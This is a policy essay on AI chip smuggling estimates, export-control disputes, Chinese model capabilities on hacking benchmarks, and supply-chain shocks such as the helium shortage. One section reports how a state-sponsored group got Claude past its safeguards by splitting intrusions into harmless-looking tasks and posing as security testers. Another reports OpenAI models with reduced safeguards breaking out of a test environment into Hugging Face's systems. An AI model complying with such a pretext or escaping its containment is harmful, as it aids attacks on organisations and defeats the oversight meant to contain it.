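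Smuggled chips must be diverted from the legal supply chain and then sold in China, so Epoch AI estimated the number at each stage. To estimate diversion, it added up allegations from indictments, a plea deal and news investigations. These covered about 157,000 chips, with the computing capacity of about 282,000 Nvidia H100s. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine tenths of that capacity, and no court has ruled that the chips in either case were smuggled.

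Epoch AI then reduced the figure to allow for false reports and for chips that went missing but never reached China. It counted between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case, and between none and all of the 50,000 processors that Megaspeed could not be shown to have. It then scaled the total up to include undetected smuggling.

The result depends mostly on that last step. If 150,000 H100e in known cases really reached China, the true total would be about 190,000 if investigators had found 80% of all smuggling, 600,000 if they had found 25%, and 1.5 million if they had found 10%. Epoch AI gives the plausible range as 10% to 80% in its text, but as 10% to 60% in one of its notes. The middle value of about 25% comes from comparisons with tax evasion, where the authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. Epoch AI expects a higher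 rate than for drug smuggling, because catching a chip dealer once can expose years of earlier sales. This is reasonable, but there is no direct evidence that chip smuggling resembles tax evasion. After all the adjustments, the diversion method gave a median of 530,000 H100e.

To estimate smuggling from resales, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sold. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, and Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. For yearly sales per dealer, it used a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips. It raised the upper limit to an annual rate of 40,000 for the months when the United States blocked the H20, because one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through dealers, and it added the rest. The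 median estimate was 700,000.

The combined estimate averages random draws from the two models, with more weight on the diversion model. Averaging narrows the interval, which makes sense when two methods go wrong for different reasons. But both models use some of the same news reports, so the published interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

Two earlier estimates were lower, though their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. For CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, modelled smuggling in 2024. They drew on reports from six news outlets and searched three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 offers of controlled chips. ChinaTalk extended their figure to 2025. These are the three estimates as Epoch AI compares them, with 90% intervals in brackets:

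| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes smugglers moved more powerful chips. It counts about half of the 2025 chips as Blackwells, whereas ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. The similarity of the three estimates is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. A mistake in the CNAS work would therefore affect all three.

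Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) later claimed in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip-research company SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Converting this power figure to H100e would require knowing which models they were, because newer chips do more work for the same power.

Smuggling pays well compared with the likely fines. In February 2026, the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company through South Korea. The fine was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. If investigators caught a quarter of all shipments and always imposed that maximum, the average fine would be half the shipment's value. Smuggled servers sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, so the mark-up would match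 or exceed the average fine. Smugglers also risk prison, but a shell company can disappear before it pays anything. BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls, less than half of the $140 million that CNAS calculated smugglers had probably made from just three reported cases.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged several people connected with it, including a co-founder who sat on its board. They allege that the defendants sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company in order to send them on to China. Feith describes the case as potentially the largest of its kind in the history of American export controls.

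The indictment alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. It also alleges that the front company had no room to store or use the servers it bought, and that most of them went to China through brokers. It does not trace the whole $2.5 billion to China, so reports of "$2.5 billion smuggled" go further than the charges, which are unproven.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, but when Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI bases its estimate on this gap of about 50,000. The gap is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show where the processors are.

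Commerce opened an investigation in 2024. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, American agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singapore's police, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia, and Malaysia is investigating whether the chips later left the country. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says inspections by BIS, Malaysian officials and Nvidia found no violations.

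BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). It did not state that diversion had happened. A listing is a precaution, so a government can restrict a company on suspicion, without the proof of what the company did that a criminal conviction would require.

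The listing may change little in practice. Chris McGuire, a former export-control official quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, noticed that BIS had left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. He argued that without it, Megaspeed could still buy Nvidia processors, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware disagrees about the most advanced chips, because another rule already covers those wherever they are made. Because of the listing, BIS will also presume refusal when someone applies to supply Megaspeed, instead of judging the application on its merits.

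### Treasury against Commerce

Officials from several departments wanted to blacklist Megaspeed long before November. The delay became a public dispute after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia reinstated him two weeks later, on the day of the blacklisting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had supported a listing for months, but that "Commerce has the pen", as quoted in Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

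What happened in private is less certain. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Bessent asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at a White House meeting why Megaspeed was not on the list. The sources claimed that Lutnick had resisted for a year because he feared worsening the trade war with China. A Commerce spokesperson denied that the conversation took place. The New York Times also reported that a senior Commerce official stopped an inquiry into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened, which a person familiar with the inquiry denied to the Associated Press. However, President Trump publicly suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

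BIS added no company to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). BIS announced the November rule on renting but described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Commerce still has to enforce the rule, and ChinaTalk doubts that it will do so firmly.

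### What Huawei can make

If smuggling and renting both became harder, Chinese AI companies would depend mostly on Huawei. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose figures Feith cites, expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the 6.89 million it expects from American companies. By TPP, a B300 counts as about 3.4 H100s, so Huawei's 2026 output would equal roughly 210,000 to 550,000 H100s. Even the top of that range is below Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled through 2025, though the comparison is rough because TPP and H100e rate chips differently.

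Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by linking very large numbers of them, and it says that its clusters approach the performance of leading American systems. DeepSeek has been training its next model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to people familiar with the work quoted in Hindustan Times. But linking chips doesn't increase the number that Huawei can make.

Memory also limits how many AI processors Huawei can make. Each one needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the three companies that make most of it are South Korean or American. American export controls cover HBM itself, so Huawei has to rely on stockpiles, smuggled memory or Chinese producers. If Huawei had enough HBM for only 300,000 processors, it could finish only 300,000 even if a foundry could make a million, and more lithography machines would not help. The United States has so far held off blacklisting CXMT, the Chinese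 memory maker best placed to supply Huawei.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Nvidia argues that chip export controls help Huawei. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy Nvidia's processors will buy Huawei's, which helps pay for Huawei's next design. The laboratory's engineers also rewrite their software to run on Huawei's chips, so they have less reason to switch back. On this view, the United States gains a few years of advantage but ends up with a stronger competitor and no influence over that competitor's customers.

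Feith replies that China set out to become self-reliant before the chip controls existed, and that it came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American restrictions. Feith also argues that selling China more chips would only subsidise its AI companies. The examples from other industries show that China would try to build its own chip industry even without controls, but they do not rule out Nvidia's claim that controls speed up that effort.

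Beijing's restrictions on the H20 are better evidence against Nvidia's argument. The Chinese government was protecting Huawei's market on its own initiative, so looser American rules might not have won back many customers. But it may have done so partly because Washington had already cut off supplies once, in which case the controls contributed to its decision. DeepSeek's V5 will be a useful test, because if DeepSeek trains it successfully, mainly on Huawei's chips, other laboratories will have less reason to wait for Nvidia's.

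The argument is also much stronger for chips than for the machines that make them. Selling Nvidia's processors to China takes customers from Huawei, but selling lithography machines would help Huawei's suppliers make more chips. So someone could accept Nvidia's whole argument about lost sales and still want to keep ASML's best machines out of China.

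## Does limiting a rival's compute make its AI less dangerous?

Supporters of chip controls expect a country with less compute to train weaker or fewer models, which would then do less harm. Chinese models trail American ones, but only by months, and a shortage of chips is only one possible reason. Weaker models are also not necessarily much safer, because an attacker needs few chips to break into a badly defended network and can rent an American model to do it. Controls matter more for activities that need enormous numbers of chips, such as running a million agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own).

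### How long a compute gap lasts

Training a model to a given level of capability takes less compute every year because researchers find better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many standard tests on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never given the same test. Using this scale, it estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year, somewhat faster than earlier estimates.

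Suppose an American developer trains a model, and a Chinese developer has only a tenth as much compute. A year later, the same capability takes a sixth of the original compute, which is still more than the Chinese developer has. After about 15 months it takes a tenth, and the Chinese developer can match the original model. The delay in years is the logarithm of the compute gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain, which here is ln 10 / ln 6, or 1.29. Other gaps and rates give these delays:

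| Compute gap | Efficiency grows 3× a year | 6× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 12 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 10× | 25 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 100× | 50 months | 31 months | 24 months |

This calculation assumes that the Chinese developer learns of each improvement as soon as the American one does, which is plausible for published research but not for methods that companies keep secret. A developer that had to find every improvement itself would fall further behind, because experiments also use chips. On the other hand, the calculation holds the Chinese developer's compute constant, and any growth in it would shorten the delay. The 15 months is only the time needed to match the original model, and by then the American developer will have a better one.

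The measured gap between open-weight and closed models is shorter. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the two on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer attacks on simulated networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. However, the closed models it matched predate the big jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in April 2026, and AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat that jump as quickly.

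At sixfold yearly gains, a compute gap of only two- to threefold would explain a lag of four to seven months. The real gap appears to be wider. By ChinaTalk's central estimate, Chinese companies can use about a seventh of the world's AI compute, while the United States hosts 72%. That is roughly a fivefold gap, which should produce a lag of nearly 11 months. The comparison is crude, because national totals do not show how much compute a developer put into one model, but it suggests that Chinese developers have some way of making up for their lack of chips.

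### What Kimi K3 could do

The best-documented Chinese model is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026 and published its weights soon afterwards. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

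ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a working attack. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model. But Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage on any of the flaws, while the best closed models reached it on about 20.

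The other test was an attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

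Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. A model with a true success rate of one in three would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 10% of the time. The simulated network was also easier than a real one because it had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had left a route through it. AISI and CAISI ran only a few tests because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted, and based their overall rating on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

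Later tests had similar results. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but that it had no confirmed successes on Irregular's harder set of problems. The best closed models had meanwhile improved, and in September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench.

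Kimi K3 may not show what a developer can do without American chips. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on Nvidia chips that the United States had barred from export to China. Moonshot had not replied. If the accusation is true, the export controls failed to keep those chips from Moonshot, which might have been further behind with only legal ones.

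### Copying a model through its answers

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training one's own model to give similar answers. This training still requires chips, but it avoids some of the compute that the stronger model's developer spent finding out what works. If distillation halved the compute a developer needed, a tenfold gap would have the effect of a fivefold one, and the delay calculated above would fall from 15 months to under 11.

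Chip controls don't prevent distillation, because the copier buys answers rather than chips. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team of distilling Claude on a large scale. It is unclear how much Moonshot gained. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that some experts doubt the White House's claim that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable, Anthropic's most advanced public model. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks distillation clearly helped, but he attributes many of the gains to the model's unusual size. He puts Kimi K3 about six months behind the best closed models, in line with the existing Chinese trend. That is some evidence that distillation didn't suddenly close the gap, but Chinese developers may have relied on it all along, in which case the trend already includes its effect.

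A copied model may also inherit gaps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 is so poor at writing exploits. Plausibly, American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so developers copying their models collect few good answers about it. If so, a safeguard meant to stop hackers from using a closed model also limits what other developers can copy from it.

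Only the company that hosts a model is well placed to notice distillation, by spotting accounts that ask huge numbers of questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly asked the US government to consider restricting the release of open-weight models built through unauthorised distillation. This would benefit the two companies commercially as well as protect security, but it would do little about copies that people had already downloaded.

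### An attack that needed no Chinese chips

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude to break into organisations around the world. It called the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

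The attackers built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's software-writing agent. A person entered a target, and the program split the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless alone, such as scanning a server or testing a password. The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude then mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. In one example, Claude worked on breaking in for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

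Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Most of their tools were standard open-source programs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the way the attackers coordinated these tools and the volume of work they got through were new.

Tighter limits on China's chips would not have stopped this campaign, because the attackers sent their requests to an American company, Anthropic, and used its compute. That also meant Anthropic could see them. The attack lasted long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems, and at its peak Claude was handling several operations a second. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer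 would have been monitoring how it used the model.

But the attackers had already stolen data by the time they were detected, and there are signs that they had passed their access on to other teams. Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which can only see how people use its own models. Anthropic also has an interest in the story. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that AI companies in need of investment mix product launches with announcements about how dangerous AI could be. However, Anthropic's account is detailed and includes Claude's failures and the intrusions the company did not prevent.

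### What an attack costs

By December 2026, AISI had built Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

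At that price, $1 million buys about 5,950 attempts, which is not an estimate of break-ins at real companies. The calculation treats the median cost as the average, and covers only the model's use, not the staff who choose targets or the work of staying hidden. The models had no safeguards and faced no human defenders. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave them access to internal systems at the start, though no passwords. An outside attacker would first have to gain that access, and would need a version of the model that did not refuse.

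Older and weaker models cost less per attempt but achieve less:

| Model | Simulated network | Cost of a run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | $168 (median) | Succeeded in all 12 runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | $429 (median) | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Last Ones | About $85 | Got about as far as GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | About $46 | Reached step 11 of 32 on average |
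| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | $1.19 | Did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The Chinese models are cheap to use for tasks within their ability. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Opus 4.5 on short tasks that both always solved. V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, and Opus cost $12.50. These figures use advertised prices, so a user who rents chips to run an open-weight model may pay more or less.

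Cheap attempts can make up for a low success rate. A model that succeeds one time in ten needs ten attempts on average. Even if each attempt with Kimi K3 cost $200, a successful attack on a network like The Last Ones would cost about $2,000, which a criminal gang could afford. But each failed attempt would give a watchful company a chance to notice. Repeated attempts also don't help if a model cannot do the task at all. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time on Zero Energy.

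These attacks also need few chips. To make 5,950 attempts of 15.4 hours each within 30 days, an attacker would have to run about 127 at once. If each attempt took up a whole server of eight H100s, the attacker would need about 1,000 H100s, or less than 0.04% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use. This is probably an overestimate of the chips needed, since one server normally handles many users. No realistic chip control would keep a government from getting that much compute.

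### Do weaker models do less harm?

Many attackers don't need the best model. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, in the year to August 2026, 88% of the incidents at large organisations covered by a report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre began in one of four familiar ways: attackers exploited software open to the internet, sent deceptive messages, misused real accounts or got in through remote-access services. A model that is six months behind can help with all of these. It would be much less useful against a hardened network or an up-to-date browser, so a lead in compute does most to protect organisations that already defend themselves well.

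AI-assisted attacks seem to be increasing. Organisations reported more of them to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The figures do not show which models the attackers used, so they cannot show whether restricting Chinese compute would have helped.

A delay is still useful if defenders use it to secure their systems. The NCSC expects open-weight models as good at hacking as OpenAI's Astra models to appear during 2027, and advises organisations to fix serious flaws within hours. A few extra months help a browser company that can send an update to all its users. An energy company may be unable to fix the flaws in decades-old control equipment, so a delay helps it only if it uses the time to disconnect or replace that equipment.

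A developer's choices also affect how dangerous its model is, whatever compute it has. In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training data and exercises. This cut the model's score on Moonshot's own test from 90.5% to 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The new model still beat its predecessor, so the curbs slowed the growth in Kimi's hacking ability but did not reverse it. The Chinese government had just proposed its own export controls on AI tools for writing malware. American developers with plenty of compute have caused harm too. In July 2026, OpenAI ran several models with reduced safeguards in a test environment that it believed was isolated, and the models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who ran the test for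 removing the safeguards and failing to isolate the models properly.

### What a shortage of chips still prevents

The best defense of chip controls is that they reduce dangers greater than a few attacks. Compute limits how many agents a country can run, how fast its researchers can improve their models and how widely its government and industry can use them. Even if each agent needed only one H100, a million agents would take up more than a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies, which is equivalent to 2.8 million H100s. The United States could run several times as many agents. Mowshowitz argues that a strong Chinese model is a reason to keep the controls, because more chips would let China run more copies of that model and build a better one.

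This seems right for projects on that scale, such as monitoring a whole population's messages or handing most AI research over to agents. Inefficient models make the shortage worse. Semafor reports that Kimi K3 uses far more tokens than American models, so each task takes up chips for longer. Mowshowitz noted that access to Kimi K3 was patchy at first. This could be due to a lack of chips or a rush of new users.

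The effect on research is harder to measure, but it may matter more. A developer with few chips has to cut back its experiments to serve more customers. When models are improving quickly, even a short lag leaves a developer well behind. Only eight months passed between the first time a model beat The Last Ones, the easier network, and AISI's report that two models had beaten Zero Energy. A Chinese developer four to seven months behind could therefore have a model not much more capable than the first one to beat The Last Ones.

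Chip controls on China limit how many copies of a model Chinese organisations can run. They might also delay a model's release. But once Moonshot publishes a model's weights, a criminal group in any country can run it on rented chips, and the controls cannot limit how many copies such groups run.

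## What would interrupt the supply of AI chips?

A war, an earthquake or a shortage of one minor ingredient could interrupt the supply of AI chips to every country, not only those under export controls. In 2026, the war with Iran cut off about 30% of the world's helium, which chip factories need. The factories kept running, mainly because they could buy helium elsewhere. Nobody could replace Taiwan's chip factories that quickly, so losing them would be far more serious.

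### The helium shock

Chip factories use about a quarter of the world's helium, a by-product of natural gas. They use it to cool wafers, the silicon discs on which they print circuits, and have no affordable alternative. A physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) said that neon might cost 10,000 times as much.

The war began on 28 February. On 2 March, Iranian drone strikes shut down Ras Laffan, the complex where Qatar produces its helium. Two days later, the state company QatarEnergy declared force majeure, which released it from its delivery contracts. Iran had also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Missiles hit Ras Laffan again on 18 March and did damage that could take years to repair.

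Most early forecasts were gloomy. Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* reported a helium consultant's warning about an outage lasting more than about two weeks. On 21 March, Chan (2026) wrote in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* that he expected shortages to start causing problems within a few weeks. According to Noon Post, South Korean government sources thought Samsung and SK Hynix had enough helium to last until June and saw the real risk in the second half of the year. Qatar Financial Centre's *Helium under pressure* warned of "meaningful constraints" on chipmaking if the disruption lasted through the summer.

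These forecasters had good reasons to worry. South Korea had bought about two-thirds of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Liquid helium is also hard to store because it gradually warms and turns back into gas. In Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*, a former gas-company executive estimated that chipmakers could store only about six weeks' supply.

Josh You was more optimistic in Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026). He said he knew little about helium, but reasoned that the makers of AI chips and high-bandwidth memory were among its most profitable users and would be the last to go without.

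He turned out to be right. In late June, Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, found that chip plants around the world were still running at their usual pace. TSMC expected no significant impact, and the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported none. The companies had long-term contracts with several suppliers, who bought helium from several countries. Suppliers also stored far more helium in underground salt caverns than chipmakers could keep at their factories. Some users can recycle helium, but none of the companies that Petroni and Orru cite gave this as a reason for avoiding disruption.

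According to a Moody's analyst, the caverns hold more helium than the chip industry uses in a year. If the caverns were full and only chipmakers used them, replacing just the 30% of supply that had come from Qatar, the helium would last over three years. If every industry used them to replace its lost Qatari supply, the same amount would last about ten months. The caverns therefore gave chipmakers plenty of time, but only as long as other users bought less.

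High prices shifted the helium shortage onto other users, because chipmakers could afford to keep buying. Before the war, chipmakers used about 25 of every 100 units of helium. Without Qatar, 70 units remained. If chipmakers still bought their 25, everyone else would have had to share 45 units instead of 75, a cut of 40%, before any help from reserves or extra production. A chipmaker barely notices the price of helium, but a university laboratory may have to stop an experiment because of it.

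### The second half of 2026

The factories also kept running through the months that the South Korean officials had feared. At the end of July, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported no broad disruption in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. In November, a chemistry professor told Marketplace that she had not heard of any plant shutting down. That is weak evidence by itself, and chipmakers have an interest in reassuring their investors, but TSMC or Samsung would have struggled to hide a long stoppage. Polar Semiconductor, a smaller American manufacturer, disclosed that one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries.

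Helium prices rose much as the pessimists had expected. Seven months after the strikes, the spot price had tripled, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*, and Qatar expected repairs at Ras Laffan to take at least three years.

Taiwan's experience is the best evidence that a large import share need not lead to large losses. Its chipmakers got nearly 88% of their imported rare gases, a group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Taiwanese buyers needed only a new contract and shipping to replace Qatari helium, because helium from Texas works just as well. Ranking chokepoints by import share would still have put the Qatari supply near the top.

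They now depend heavily on the United States instead. By July it had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in Wang (2026), *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. American helium exports rose 70% after the war began. Most American helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming, and the US government sold its own helium reserve in 2024. In October 2026 the Energy Department classed helium as a critical material, which makes more federal money available to producers. An official quoted in La Nación's *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors* called helium a potential "single point of failure".

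Other governments made the shortage worse. Russia restricted helium exports in April to protect its domestic supply, and China temporarily banned them. If an accident cut helium production in Wyoming during another closure of Hormuz, the shortage would be much harder to absorb than the loss of Qatar's supply alone, especially if every country with helium stopped exporting it.

### Power for the factories

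The closure of Hormuz also cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG), and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas. According to You's calculations, TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's total, at a cost of roughly $3 billion, or about 3% of its revenue. He concluded that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten chip production.

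Electricity rationing would threaten chip production more than high prices would, because a factory can't buy power that the grid doesn't have. Taiwan and South Korea were expected to cut off other businesses before chip factories. Taiwan's government also said that a major gas-producing country had promised to meet the island's needs.

Expensive energy is more likely to reduce the demand for chips than the supply. Existing data centres will usually keep running, since an H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and rents for over $15,000. A planned data centre in Europe or Asia might not go ahead if an energy crunch added 10% to 20% to its total cost. Another of You's concerns was funding from the Gulf states, which had reportedly planned $300 billion of AI investments and were under attack. Iran also hit data centres there. But the large American technology companies pay for most new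 AI data centres from their profits and borrowing, so he did not think losing Gulf money would be critical.

### Interruptions that governments cause

China could interrupt chip production without a war. It supplies more than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials and has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Rare earths are a group of metals whose uses include the magnets inside chipmaking machines.

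In October 2025, China announced controls on rare-earth exports, some of which also covered goods made abroad with Chinese material. It suspended them the following month under a trade truce with the United States. In November 2026, it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (Powell 2026, *Ever heard of Fluorspar?*). The two countries' summit in Shenzhen that month ended without a further extension (Miller, *The chip war's next battleground*).

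China suspended the October controls so soon that nobody knows how much chip production they would have stopped. Their clearest effect was that the United States shelved its extension of the Entity List. China's threat worked without stopping any factories, but rare earths may not have been the only reason for the US decision, since the United States also wanted other things from the truce.

A dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia stopped factories that made cars rather than AI servers. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands, makes simple chips that often cost a few cents each. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government gave itself power over major decisions at the company, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of its chips. Honda halted production at a factory in Mexico and reduced it in the United States and Canada. China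 began allowing exports again within weeks, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

The Nexperia case is a warning for AI because servers also contain many cheap components, such as the chips that regulate their power supply. Unlike helium, these parts are not all interchangeable, so a manufacturer may have to test a replacement before using it, and paying more does not shorten the testing. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warns in *Chained to China* (2025) that cheap Chinese production could drive other makers of such older types of chip out of business and leave the United States dependent on China for these chips.

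China could also reduce supplies without announcing a restriction. Powell, a commentator, gives the example of nitrogen trifluoride and tungsten hexafluoride, gases that chip factories use to clean equipment and deposit metal. China makes much of the world's supply, and its own growing chip industry needs more of both. If Chinese producers served domestic customers first, foreign factories would get whatever was left. This mechanism is plausible, but it has not caused a shortage so far.

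The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) recommends stockpiling minerals and having chipmakers approve second suppliers in advance, and it rejects full American self-sufficiency as unrealistic. Events in 2025 and 2026 support this advice. Helium users had reserves and other suppliers when they needed them, while carmakers had too few approved replacements for Nexperia's chips.

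### If Taiwan's factories stopped

Taiwan makes about 90% of leading-edge AI chips, so factories elsewhere could replace very little of its output at first. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. That took more than four years in peacetime, with help from engineers and suppliers in Taiwan who might be unreachable during a war. Expanding an existing factory should be quicker than building a new one, but it would still need specialised machines from companies with long backlogs of orders.

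China could stop Taiwan's chip factories without damaging them by blockading the island. Taiwan can import natural gas only by ship, so a blockade could leave the factories short of electricity. TSMC could also run out of chemicals. Chipmakers got through the Hormuz crisis by outbidding other customers for the remaining supplies, but paying more would not help much if ships could not reach Taiwan's ports.

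Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled five possible futures for Taiwan, ranging from war to rapprochement. In the worst, a war between the United States and China, the world economy loses about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global output. This would be a bigger shock than the Covid-19 pandemic or the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

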